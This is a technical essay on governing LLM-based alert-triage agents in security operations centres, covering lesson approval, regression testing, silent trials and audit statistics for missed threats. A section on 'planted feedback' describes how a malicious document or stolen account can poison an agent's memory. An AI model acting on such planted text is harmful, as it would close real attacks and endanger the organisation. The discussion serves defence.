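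In other disagreements, two analysts agree on the evidence but choose differently, and neither is mistaken, because they weigh false alarms and missed threats differently. Suppose both think an email has a 3% chance of being an attack. If a false alarm does harm c and a missed threat does harm L, escalating is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds c / (c + L). An analyst who thinks a missed threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should escalate anything above about 1%, including this email. A colleague who thinks a missed threat is only 20 times as bad has a threshold of nearly 5%, and so closes the email.

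Tolerances also vary between organisations. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by limits that each site sets for itself, including how many false alarms and how many uninvestigated alerts it will accept. Managers and analysts within a SOC may also want different things. *REFINE* cites interviews by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) that found disagreements between the two groups, which made SOCs less effective if left unaddressed. Sometimes people only define terms differently. For example, researchers disagree on whether an alert with a legitimate cause, such as a scheduled security scan, counts as a false positive.

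A reviewer can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking what evidence would change either person's mind. If a contract or a log entry would settle the disagreement, somebody should look it up. If no evidence would, the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and the manager responsible for that risk should decide once, in the agent's standing instructions. Otherwise the agent's risk tolerance will depend on which analysts write the most feedback.

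### Accepting, disputing and retiring lessons

None of these studies compared ways of approving lessons in a working SOC, but their findings support some rules. The first is to let many people propose lessons and few approve them, because the person who knows about the benefits contract may work in human resources, and the one who knows about a scanner may be the newest analyst. Seniority and confidence don't predict good explanations, so neither is a good reason to let someone approve their own lesson.

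A second approval takes time, so it makes sense to require one mainly where a mistake would stay hidden. The periods in this table are only illustrative:

| What the lesson does | Who must agree | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates more alerts | The analyst who wrote it | After a year, unless renewed |
| Closes alerts about one named sender, machine or service | A second analyst, who checks the fact | When the contract, test or project ends |
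| Closes a whole type of alert, or affects payments or administrators' accounts | The head of the SOC and the system's owner | After three months, unless renewed |
| Changes how much risk the agent accepts | The manager responsible for that risk | At the next policy review |

The second analyst should judge the original email before reading the first analyst's reason. Trying the lesson's wording on a few short examples also helps. Zhou and colleagues' system does this automatically before it activates a check on a rule. It generates cases that comply with the rule, break it or fall outside its scope, and a separate model labels them without seeing the intended answers. Two analysts can do the same in a few minutes. If they apply the lesson differently, its wording is ambiguous, and the agent shouldn't use it yet. Zhou and colleagues likewise keep ambiguous rules inactive.

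*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a useful way to keep records of corrections. When an expert corrects the agent, the system drafts a rule with narrow conditions, checks it against existing rules and backs up the old set. It records who approved the rule, when, and for which cases, and staff can switch a rule off without deleting it. If a new rule fails to match its case, the model broadens the conditions automatically. This changes the rule, so whoever approved the first version should review the broader one.

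When two lessons conflict, neither the older nor the newer should take precedence by default. Often both are right under different conditions. For example, one analyst may have closed a notice from the benefits provider in May, and another may have escalated one in December, after the contract ended. Adding the dates to both lessons resolves that conflict. Someone with access to the records can settle a conflict about facts, and the manager can settle one about risk. Until then, the SOC should suspend whichever lesson closes alerts, so that the agent doesn't rely on it and people are more likely to see the disputed cases. Microsoft's agent instead keeps the earlier lesson in use until an administrator rejects it, even if that lesson closes alerts.

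A lesson about a supplier or a security test needs an expiry date, but a rule that the firm never asks for passwords by email can stay until somebody changes the policy. If the product has no expiry setting, the team can keep the dates in a shared calendar and have an administrator reject each lesson on its expiry date.

### Planted feedback

An attacker who can influence what an agent remembers may need to deceive it only once. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) explains that a malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. Only 18 of the 116 papers in the survey are about defences, and none of the benchmarks it covers tests for attacks that build up across sessions.

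The main defence is to separate evidence from instruction. The agent should judge text in an email, attachment or log as evidence, and that text should never become a lesson by itself, even if it looks like a note from the security team. The same applies to comments from employees who report emails. Only signed-in staff with permission to teach the agent should be able to add lessons, through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

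Attackers then have a reason to steal those staff accounts, and staff could also misuse them. If a second person must approve any lesson that closes alerts, nobody can plant one using a single account. Narrow conditions and expiry dates limit the damage if a planted lesson gets through, and a record of each lesson's author and original case lets investigators find every other lesson written from the same account. Filters that look for malicious text are a weaker safeguard, because a planted lesson can look exactly like an ordinary one, such as a sentence saying that a certain sender is genuine.

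## Testing a change before the agent uses it

A lesson can be true, carefully worded and approved by two people, and still change the agent's verdict on emails that neither of them had in mind. Somebody has to run the changed agent on many other cases to see which verdicts change, because rereading the lesson won't reveal those emails.

Software developers routinely test changes for regressions, where a change made for one purpose breaks something that used to work. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, measured how much regression occurs when agents rewrite their own skills, using four rewriting methods on three sets of tasks. Without protection, accuracy on older tasks fell by an average of 13.9 percentage points as the agents adapted to new ones. When each edit had to pass the skill's own tests before taking effect, accuracy on older tasks fell by 5.0 points. Accuracy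 on the new tasks was only about one point lower than without the tests.

Yi and colleagues tested the agent's steps as well as its final answers. They describe an edit that improved how an agent ranked search results but dropped the step that removed duplicates. When a search returned no duplicates, the final answers still matched, so the edit would have passed a test of answers alone. A triage agent could fail in the same way if it correctly closed one email without checking where its link led, because it might then also close an email whose link led to a fake sign-in page.

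Regressions are hard to spot by reading. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to judge edits from a collection in which half were harmful. Showing the students the tests raised their accuracy from 54.8%, little better than guessing, to 84.6%, and cut the typical review time by about a third. An analyst who only reads the preview of a lesson is probably in a similar position to the students without the tests.

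### How REFINE revises a skill

Chen and colleagues built testing into the process that writes the skill. Their system, REFINE, comes mainly from the Chinese technology company Baidu. It starts with 100 past alerts of one type, each with the verdict that a large company's analysts gave it, and produces a skill for triaging alerts of that type. The aim is to

maximise Accuracy(S) subject to Recall(S) = 1.0

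where S is a version of the skill and both figures come from the 100 alerts. In other words, a version must escalate every alert that the analysts escalated. Among the versions that do, the best is the one that closes the most harmless alerts.

A language model first reads all 100 alerts together, looking for what separates the threats from the harmless alerts and for cases that are easy to confuse. It then writes an initial version.

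REFINE then works in small batches. It picks an existing version of the skill and five alerts, giving priority to threats that the version missed, then to false alarms, then to alerts it got right. The agent triages the five alerts. A language model compares the agent's reasoning with the analysts' verdicts and rewrites the skill. The model's instructions set much the same requirements as those for a good correction. A rule for dismissing alerts must state when it applies, when it doesn't, and what happens if it conflicts with signs of an attack.

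The model can rewrite the skill up to three times per batch, because an edit that removes false alarms often makes the skill miss a threat, which the next edit has to fix. REFINE keeps a rewrite only if recall on the five alerts has not fallen and either recall or accuracy has risen; otherwise the batch ends.

After each batch of five alerts, a recall gate discards any version that missed a threat. REFINE then tests the most accurate remaining version on all 100 alerts. The gate saves computing time, since a full test takes 20 times as many runs as one batch. REFINE is limited to 1,000 single-alert runs for each type of alert, so it can fully test fewer than ten versions.

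A version that misses a threat in the full test can stay in the pool, because another edit may fix it. When the budget runs out, a final recall gate rules out every version that missed a threat among the 100 alerts, and REFINE picks the most accurate of the rest. If no version passes, REFINE produces no skill and people triage the alerts as before.

Chen and colleagues tested this procedure on alerts about suspicious programs, with and without some of its parts. The full procedure produced an acceptable skill in all three runs. Without the initial overview of all 100 alerts, no run produced one, although average accuracy was slightly higher (0.783, compared with 0.763 for the full procedure). Without the repeated rewrites and the recall gate, one of three runs produced an acceptable skill. They removed those two parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

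### One run on credential-theft alerts

The most detailed record is of a run on alerts that Chen and colleagues call NTLM-Hash. They concern programs that access LSASS, the part of Windows that handles log-ins and holds password data in memory. Attackers do this to steal credentials, but security products and ordinary applications can set off the same alerts. The 100 alerts included eight threats. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that Chen and colleagues report for each version:

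| Version | Revised from | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Threats caught (of 8) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 56 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 | 0 | 86 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 22 | 7 | 77 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 8 | 79 |
| 4 | 0 | 91 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 94 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 87 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 5 | 91 | 8 | 9 |

Version 0 escalated almost half of the harmless alerts. Version 1 added a rule for dismissing alerts about "trusted" software that met four conditions. Accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.86, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75 because the rule also dismissed two of the eight threats.

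The order in which REFINE chooses alerts may explain this. Version 0 had missed no threats, so the five alerts used for the first revision were probably all unnecessary escalations. A model given only unnecessary escalations will tend to write rules for closing alerts. Analysts' everyday corrections have the same imbalance.

Versions 2 and 3 were attempts to repair version 1. Each gave the right verdict on all five alerts in its batch, but they then got only 22 and 21 right out of 100, because both had gone back to escalating nearly everything. A team that tested its correction only on a handful of recent cases would have approved either of them. REFINE allows only two revisions of any version, so the search abandoned this branch and returned to version 0.

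Version 4 gave more weight to what a program did than to any single clue about it. Version 5 refined the test for trusting a program, relying on a valid digital signature and the vendor's usual installation folder. It had the highest accuracy of the run, 0.94, but it dismissed one threat, a little-known program with a valid signature and no other identifying information. Versions 6 and 7 both fixed that mistake. The final gate rejected version 5 and selected version 7, which had an accuracy of 0.91 and full recall. Compared with version 5, version 7 would give the company four more false alarms and catch one more threat.

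To decide which versions to build on, REFINE awards three points for each harmless alert closed and one for each threat caught, and deducts one for each threat missed. Version 5 scores 267 and version 7 scores 257, so without the gate, the search would have favored version 5 and accepted a missed threat in exchange for closing more harmless alerts.

Chen and colleagues argue that a penalty for missed threats could not replace the gate, because one edit to a text can lower recall by a quarter, leaving no gradual trade-off along which to tune the penalty. This argument may hold for the search, but it is less convincing for the final choice. If the score were accuracy minus λ times the share of threats missed, any λ above 0.24 would have ranked version 7 first in this run. A practical advantage of the gate is that it can reject every version, whereas a penalised score always ranks one first,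 even if all the candidates miss threats.

### Results on later alerts

Chen and colleagues then tried the finished skills on 150 alerts of each type from a later period. They compared REFINE with two general methods for improving an agent's instructions. ACE accumulates rules in a growing playbook, while GEPA rewrites instructions after reflecting on errors and keeps a varied pool of good versions. All three used the same model (DeepSeek-V3.2), the same 100 alerts and the same budget, but only REFINE had to reach full recall. The figures are averages of three runs:

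| Type of alert | Method | Accuracy, first 100 | Recall, first 100 | Accuracy, later 150 | Recall, later 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | REFINE | 0.780 | 1.000 | 0.630 | 1.000 |
| | ACE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.717 | 0.843 |
| | GEPA | 0.767 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.847 |
| Suspicious programs (Host-Process) | REFINE | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.807 |
| | ACE | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.580 |
| | GEPA | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.730 | 0.490 |
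| Credential theft (NTLM-Hash) | REFINE | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 1.000 |
| | ACE | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.917 |
| | GEPA | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.873 | 0.490 |
| Contact with an attacker's server (PROC2_HEYE) | REFINE | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| | ACE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| | GEPA | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.933 |

REFINE kept full recall on three of the four alert types. On Host-Process alerts, it missed about 12 of the 60 later threats, compared with about 14 for an agent with no skill, 25 for ACE and 31 for GEPA. ACE and GEPA had therefore made the agent worse at catching these threats. A manager who compared only overall accuracy would still have approved both changes, because it rose slightly, from 0.720 without a skill to 0.753 with ACE and 0.730 with GEPA.

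Chen and colleagues checked whether ACE had produced a safe version but not chosen it by applying their final gate to ACE's versions. For phishing, none passed. For Host-Process alerts, some did, but those versions caught only 57.5% of the later threats. These results suggest that adding a strict test at the end can't replace looking for safe versions from the start.

On credential-theft alerts, REFINE achieved full recall, but its accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.537, or about 69 false alarms among the 131 harmless alerts. ACE raised about 26 false alarms and missed one or two of the 19 threats. By that comparison, a SOC should prefer REFINE's skill if it considers a missed threat more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Most SOCs probably do, but their analysts would have about twice as many alerts to review and might read each one less carefully.

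Chen and colleagues traced the fall to new software. The same detection rule produced most of the alerts in both periods, but 87.7% of the later harmless alerts came from processes (running programs) that had not appeared in the first 100 alerts. These processes belonged to newly installed security products and employee applications. The skill correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar processes, but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. Escalating a harmless alert is safer than closing a harmful one, but the skill's accuracy on past alerts poorly predicted how much work it would save.

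### What full recall on 100 alerts proves

Eight threats are too few to show that a skill rarely misses one. If a skill misses a share m of threats at random, its chance of catching all n threats in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. A skill that misses 31% of threats would therefore catch all eight about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). For the phishing set, which had 50 threats, a skill that misses about 6% would have the same chance of catching them all.

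Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the test cases are new to the skill. REFINE had rewritten its skills until they caught all 40 threats in the Host-Process set, yet the final skills missed 19% of the later threats. A skill with that miss rate would catch 40 out of 40 new threats only about once in 5,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the skills fitted the first 40 threats too closely, the later threats differed from them, or both.

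The later alerts are better evidence. The strongest result is full recall on 66 later phishing threats. The later PROC2_HEYE alerts included only five threats, too few to tell a good skill from a mediocre one. With a second model, Kimi-K2.6, REFINE again reached full recall on the first 100 alerts of every type, but Chen and colleagues do not report how those skills performed on later alerts.

Chance also affects a single test run. *WatchPoint* (2026) gave coding agents the same tasks twice, with the model's randomness set to zero, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail. Coding tasks are longer than most triage, so the rate for alerts may be lower. Even so, an agent that catches a borderline threat 70% of the time will pass three tests in a row on that threat only 34% of the time. REFINE's budget allows little more than one full pass per version.

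A more basic problem is that the labels are only the analysts' decisions. If an analyst closed a real attack, REFINE counts closing it as correct and may write a rule for closing similar ones. In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts got 12 of 72 verdicts wrong on cases chosen to vary in difficulty. Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent labels as differences in judgement rather than noise. That is reasonable when analysts differ over how much risk to accept, but overlooking an intrusion is an error.

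Wrongly escalated alerts also matter, because the gate allows no exceptions. If an analyst once escalated a harmless alert out of caution, every version that passes must escalate it too, and may also escalate many similar alerts. A SOC using this method should therefore have a second analyst recheck the escalated alerts in the set, which are few, and as many of the closed ones as time allows.

The accuracy figures also depend on the mix of alerts. Chen and colleagues deliberately included the real threats they could find, so threats made up 3% to 44% of the later sets, a larger share than in the company's ordinary alerts.

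### Four tests, in order

A SOC doesn't need REFINE to apply its main idea, which is to compare versions on many alerts and refuse any version that loses a threat. Four kinds of test suit this purpose. The cheapest comes first, and only the last lets the new version act:

| Test | Alerts used | Does the new version act? | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past alerts, with the evidence saved at the time | No | Anything that has changed since |
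| Reference set | Fixed cases with checked answers | No | Kinds of threat that the set lacks |
| Silent running | Live alerts, beside the old version | No | Threats that both versions close |
| Limited release | Live alerts of one type | Yes | Rare threats, unless people check closed alerts |

For a lesson about one named sender, replay and a few near misses are usually enough. A new skill, a new model or a lesson that tells the agent to close a whole type of alert should go through all four stages.

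To test the benefits lesson by replay, the team could run the agent with and without the lesson on the past three months of reported emails and list every verdict that changed. If the list contains only enrolment notices from the right provider, the lesson works as intended. If it also contains a message about pensions from another sender, the agent is applying the lesson too loosely. The list will usually be short even if the replay covers thousands of emails, so an analyst can read all of it.

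When the team replays an old case, the agent needs the evidence as it stood at the time. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, points out that two agents working in a live system may see different data, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. Reported emails have the same problem. A phishing page that was online in March has probably disappeared by June, so an agent that follows the link then will find nothing. Several common agent designs treat an empty search as a sign that an email is harmless, so a good version could wrongly clear the email during the replay and look unsafe. The team should save what each tool returned and feed it back during the replay. If the new version asks for evidence that the old one never collected, the team has to leave that case out or judge it by hand.

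Repeated runs help separate real changes from chance. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMoSkill*, run the old and new versions of a skill at least twice on each task. They count a stable regression only when the old version succeeds every time and the new one fails every time. They also compare the new version with the old one's past record, in case the old version's latest runs were unusually poor. The stable regression rule is sensible for ordinary tasks but too lenient for missed threats, because a version that misses the same attack in half its runs would show no stable regression. A SOC should investigate any threat that the new version misses even once.

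A reference set is smaller than the set of cases used in replay, and people have checked its answers. Replay mostly uses analysts' original verdicts, some of which are wrong. The reference set should include confirmed attacks, threats that the agent once missed, and near misses such as a notice from a look-alike domain. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which describes agents that answer questions about company filings, has a suitable rule. A new skill must improve results on the cases it targets, and every protected case that was right before must stay right. The system also tries questions outside the skill's scope to check that the skill stays inactive.

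The team should compare results by type of alert, because an average can hide a weak area. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent that investigates security incidents caught 97.1% of real threats and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms overall. For password-guessing attacks, it dismissed only 61.0% of false alarms. For faulty settings, it dismissed 82.7% but missed 6% of the real problems. These figures are averages of ten runs, which varied by one to three percentage points, so a one-point difference between two versions would mean little.

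Whoever writes a correction shouldn't choose all the cases that test it. When Yi and colleagues kept the tests fixed while a model repaired a faulty edit, 9% of the repaired versions they accepted still damaged older tasks, compared with 24% when the system wrote tests after seeing the edit. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues use one group of tasks to write a skill, a second to choose between versions and a third for the final measurement. A SOC could likewise reserve some reference cases for testing major changes, since repeated tuning against the same cases gradually makes them less informative.

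But a reference set that never changes becomes outdated. Chen and colleagues avoid accumulating old cases, because the right verdict on them can change. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, a fixed set of tests covered 71% of older tasks, and accuracy on those tasks fell by 10.6 points. When they refreshed the set every 50 rounds, it covered 86% and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Tests with wrong answers can also block good fixes. When Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty results as correct, the tests blocked 31% of good fixes, and a procedure for retiring disproved tests reduced this to 8%. A SOC can keep an old case as long as somebody reviews its answer, and should record the reason when removing one.

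The same cases are also useful when nobody at the firm has corrected anything. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) recommends rerunning them whenever a supplier releases a new model or changes a tool that the agent uses. Its tests look up current values in live systems, so a test doesn't fail only because a price or stock level has changed.

The new version now runs silently, receiving live alerts and recording its verdicts while the old version continues to do the work. This is well established in medicine, where it is called a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines one as connecting an AI system to the systems where it will work, while keeping it from affecting patient care. Practice varies, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015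 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for conducting them.

Silent running can expose mistakes that prepared cases don't reveal. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first silent run, the monitor raised a false alarm because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star rating, which would have happened every day in normal operation. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. A quiet period like this provides good evidence about false alarms but none about missed problems, which the developers tested separately with prepared failures. Similarly, if a SOC sees one real attack a month, two weeks of silent running will mostly test how the new version handles harmless alerts.

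Hiding the new version's verdicts also protects the comparison. In the chest X-ray trial in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the software's findings, so their readings were independent of it. A SOC that already uses an agent has a harder task, because its analysts still see the old version's verdicts and may follow them. When the two versions disagree, somebody who has seen neither verdict should judge the alert. This person should also judge some alerts on which the versions agreed, because both may have closed a real threat.

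A silent trial cannot show how people will behave once they see the new verdicts. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that a silent trial of medical software can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults, but can't directly establish whether the software saves time or changes doctors' decisions.

In a limited release, the last stage of testing, the new version acts on some real alerts. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes this process for the company's own triage software. Customers start with auto-closing off and a few detection rules they understand well. The agent adds notes and tags to alerts, and analysts compare its classifications with their own. Once the results are reliable, customers turn on auto-closing for high-confidence false alarms, one rule at a time. Elastic advises them to track missed threats more closely than how much the queue shrinks.

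The order is sensible, though Elastic offers no measurements showing that it works. Analysts can read the agent's notes before they decide, so their agreement with the agent during the first stage may partly reflect the notes' influence. Hiding the notes from analysts at first would give a cleaner comparison.

The team should decide in advance what would end the trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such stopping criteria for limited releases in clinical and research software. For triage, the team could stop the trial if the new version is confirmed to have closed even one threat that the old version would have escalated, or if the share of alerts that the agent closes rises suddenly. If the team sets these limits only after seeing the results, a manager who likes the shorter queue can easily dismiss the first missed threat.

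The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to expand an agent's independence in stages and withdraw that independence after failures. It also says that agents should stop and pass uncertain situations to a person, and that organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Adding notes to alerts might meet that standard, but closing alerts about possible attacks without review is much harder to describe as low-risk. A SOC that allows this needs a way to find real threats among the alerts its agent closes.

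## Measuring accuracy when most decisions go unchecked

Most of the figures on an agent's dashboard describe how much work it does. Google's *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* says customers can see the number of completed investigations, the breakdown of verdicts, users' ratings of those verdicts, the computing used and the time saved. Microsoft shows the number of "Incidents addressed" above the alert queue. This number includes every incident containing an alert that the agent judged to be a threat or a false alarm, so a wrongly closed attack adds to it just as a correct verdict does. Microsoft suggests using these figures to show the return on investment and to support decisions about extending automation.

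The announcement by cristinadagamah says that the dashboard also helps teams "monitor accuracy". But apart from volume and speed, the dashboard it describes shows only how the verdicts split between threats and false alarms. Neither company lists a figure for missed threats, and all the usual figures can improve while the agent gets worse:

| Figure | What it measures | How it can improve while the agent gets worse |
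|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Analysts' time per alert | Analysts check less |
| Alerts closed | How readily the agent closes alerts | The agent closes more real threats |
| Override rate | Disagreement on the alerts that people reviewed | Analysts approve without looking, or the agent closes doubtful alerts instead of escalating them |
| Reuse of drafts | How much of the agent's text reaches the final report | Analysts copy more, or the layout suits them better |
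| Precision | The share of escalated alerts that are real threats | The agent escalates only the obvious threats |

Developers can use customers' ratings to estimate an agent's precision, within limits. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that raises its own alerts about attacks. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Because feedback was sparse and uneven, the developers checked whether a few customers dominated the sample, and found that the ten largest contributors supplied 23% of the grades. However, the alerts that customers grade may differ from those they don't, and customers can't grade alerts that the agent never raised.

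### One month, two versions

Suppose that employees report 10,000 emails in a month, of which 200 are real threats. The table compares what two versions of an agent would do with the same emails, assuming that analysts correctly judge everything the agent escalates:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 190 | 160 |
| False alarms | 50 | 40 |
| Emails for analysts to review | 240 | 200 |
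| Override rate | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on all 10,000 emails | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Missed threats | 10 | 40 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |

If the team replaces version A with version B, the agent misses four times as many threats. Yet analysts have a sixth fewer emails to review, which saves almost seven hours a month at ten minutes per email. The override rate also falls slightly, and precision rises slightly. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and the manager couldn't calculate that drop without knowing how many threats the agent missed.

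Version B also escalates exactly 200 emails in a month with exactly 200 threats, but 40 of those emails are harmless, and 40 real threats are among the 9,800 emails it closes.

The only visible warning is that confirmed threats fall from 190 to 160. In practice, the manager would be comparing two different months and might conclude that attackers were less active in the second. Chance could also explain much of the drop, since monthly counts of this size typically differ by nearly 20 even when the underlying rate of attacks hasn't changed.

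If people know how common attacks are, they can tell that an agent is missing some when it escalates fewer alerts than there are attacks. In the benchmark built by Tsegai and colleagues, 18.0% of the alerts came from attacks, but the five common agent designs escalated only 8.5% to 14.0% of all alerts to people. Even if all those escalations had been correct, each design would have missed more than a fifth of the attack alerts. AIDA, which missed only 3.1% of them, escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Tsegai and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the correct answer for every alert, which a working SOC does not.

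### Selective labels

A SOC learns whether an alert was a real threat mainly when someone examines it, and the agent decides which alerts get examined. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

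D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a lender he once advised. The company wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

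In triage, a team learns whether an alert was a real threat when an analyst reviews it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes the probability a team wants from the one its data provide. The team wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an alert with features X is a real threat. The data instead give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that an earlier decision led someone to find out the answer. In triage, that decision is the agent's escalation of the alert. The two probabilities can differ greatly because the agent escalates alerts that already look suspicious.

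The 2018 paper suggests filling the gap with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. This could help with alerts that several analysts used to close independently. An agent's own consistency shouldn't be used this way, because an agent that has learned a bad lesson can close alerts about the same kind of attack every time.

The records alone put almost no limit on recall. Version B caught 160 threats and closed 9,800 emails that nobody examined. Its recall was 100% if all of those emails were harmless, and 1.6% (160 out of 9,960) if all were threats. The lower figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires further evidence.

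Running version B silently beside version A avoids part of this problem. If the 160 threats B catches are all among the 190 A catches, analysts still review the 30 threats that only B would close, so they can identify those errors. Once B replaces A, analysts no longer see those 30 emails. They don't see the ten threats that both versions miss in either case.

D'Amour also discusses a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who proved that a randomised trial can measure the difference between two systems despite selective labels. The same reasoning applies to triage. If the SOC randomly assigns each reported email to version A or version B, both should receive about the same number of threats, so if one version catches fewer, it must have missed more. In the example month, each version would receive half the emails, and A would catch about 95 threats while B would catch about 80. The team could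 infer, without opening any closed emails, that B had missed about 15 more threats than A.

With numbers this small, though, a gap of 15 could easily be luck, and distinguishing it from chance would take about three months of data. The trial would also measure only the difference between the versions. If both missed another hundred threats, that difference would stay the same.

People have to examine some closed alerts to estimate the number of missed threats. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions under which the examined cases can represent the rest. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is examined must be unrelated to its correct answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. Random audits meet these conditions by design, but analysts' ordinary reviews rarely do, because analysts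 may choose an email for reasons that nobody recorded.

### What a random audit can prove

In an audit sample, people judge a random selection of the agent's decisions afresh. Since analysts already review the escalated emails, the main use of an audit is to estimate how many threats are among the closed ones. Lawyers face the same question when software sorts documents for a lawsuit and nobody reads the ones it sets aside. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of those unread documents that are relevant:

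elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

For triage, FN is the number of missed threats and TN is the number of harmless emails the agent closed. Elusion is 0.10% for version A and 0.41% for version B. Both rates look excellent because threats are rare, so the team has to convert the elusion measured in an audit into recall.

If a share p of the closed emails are threats, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For version B, the chance that a monthly audit of 300 emails finds no threats is (1 − 0.0041)³⁰⁰, or about 29%. For version A it is about 74%, so a clean audit is only weak evidence that the team has the better version.

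The team can also calculate the highest rate of missed threats that is still compatible with a clean audit. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

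By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for side effects in small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 cases, the exact limit is 0.99%, compared with 1% from the rule of three.

One per cent of version B's 9,800 closed emails is 98. So even if an audit of 300 finds no mistakes, the agent could have missed up to 98 threats while catching 160, and its recall could be as low as 160 out of 258, or about 62%. A manager could truthfully report that the team checked 300 closed emails and found no mistakes, even if the agent was missing more than a third of all attacks.

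The estimate also changes sharply with each miss the audit finds, because one miss in a sample of 300 represents about 33 among all closed emails. The best estimate of recall is 100% with no misses, 83% with one, and 71% with two. For Version A, whose true recall is 95%, the audit would find exactly one miss in about 23% of months, so one bad result doesn't prove that the agent has deteriorated.

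Larger samples help, but they quickly become expensive. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of version B's 40 missed threats, the team must audit a little over 700 closed emails. Proving good performance takes far more. With 160 threats caught, recall of 95% allows only about eight misses among 9,800 closed emails. By the rule of three, the team would need a clean audit of about 3,500, more than a third of everything the agent closed. (The true requirement is somewhat lower, because such a large sample leaves fewer emails unexamined.)

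The sample sizes that vendors usually quote can be too small to measure recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise sellers of legal search software for claiming a margin of error of five percentage points from a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but recall is calculated from the relevant documents alone, and a sample of 385 may contain only a handful of those. They conclude that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may identify "a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

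*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) estimates that if 1% of documents are relevant, a random sample may need about 38,500 documents to include 385 relevant ones. At the 2% rate in the example month, the sample would need 19,250 emails, nearly twice as many as employees reported. Auditing only the closed emails is more efficient because the team already knows how many threats it caught, but it is still difficult because missed threats are rare.

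The team should fix the size of the audit in advance. Suppose the manager audits 300 of version B's closed emails, finds a missed threat, decides that the sample was unlucky and draws another. If each audit has a 29% chance of finding no missed threats, the manager has a 75% chance of getting at least one such result in four audits. Lewis and colleagues analyse a related habit in legal review, where teams stop searching as soon as estimated recall reaches their target. In their simplest example, a team aiming for 50% recall and using a sample of ten relevant documents would reach about 45% on average. Pooling the results of every planned audit avoids this bias and gives a larger sample.

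### Who judges the audit sample

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognises every threat in the sample. If auditors spot only 80%, there could be about 122 missed threats even after a clean audit of 300, and recall could be as low as 57%. The analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues got about one verdict in six wrong, so this is a realistic concern. Experts in legal search also disagree. Grossman and Cormack say that recall and precision of about 65% each are a good result when one expert's choices are measured against another's. A majority vote of three experts reaches about 75%. It is often easier to decide whether an email is phishing than whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit, but difficult emails in an audit still deserve a second opinion.

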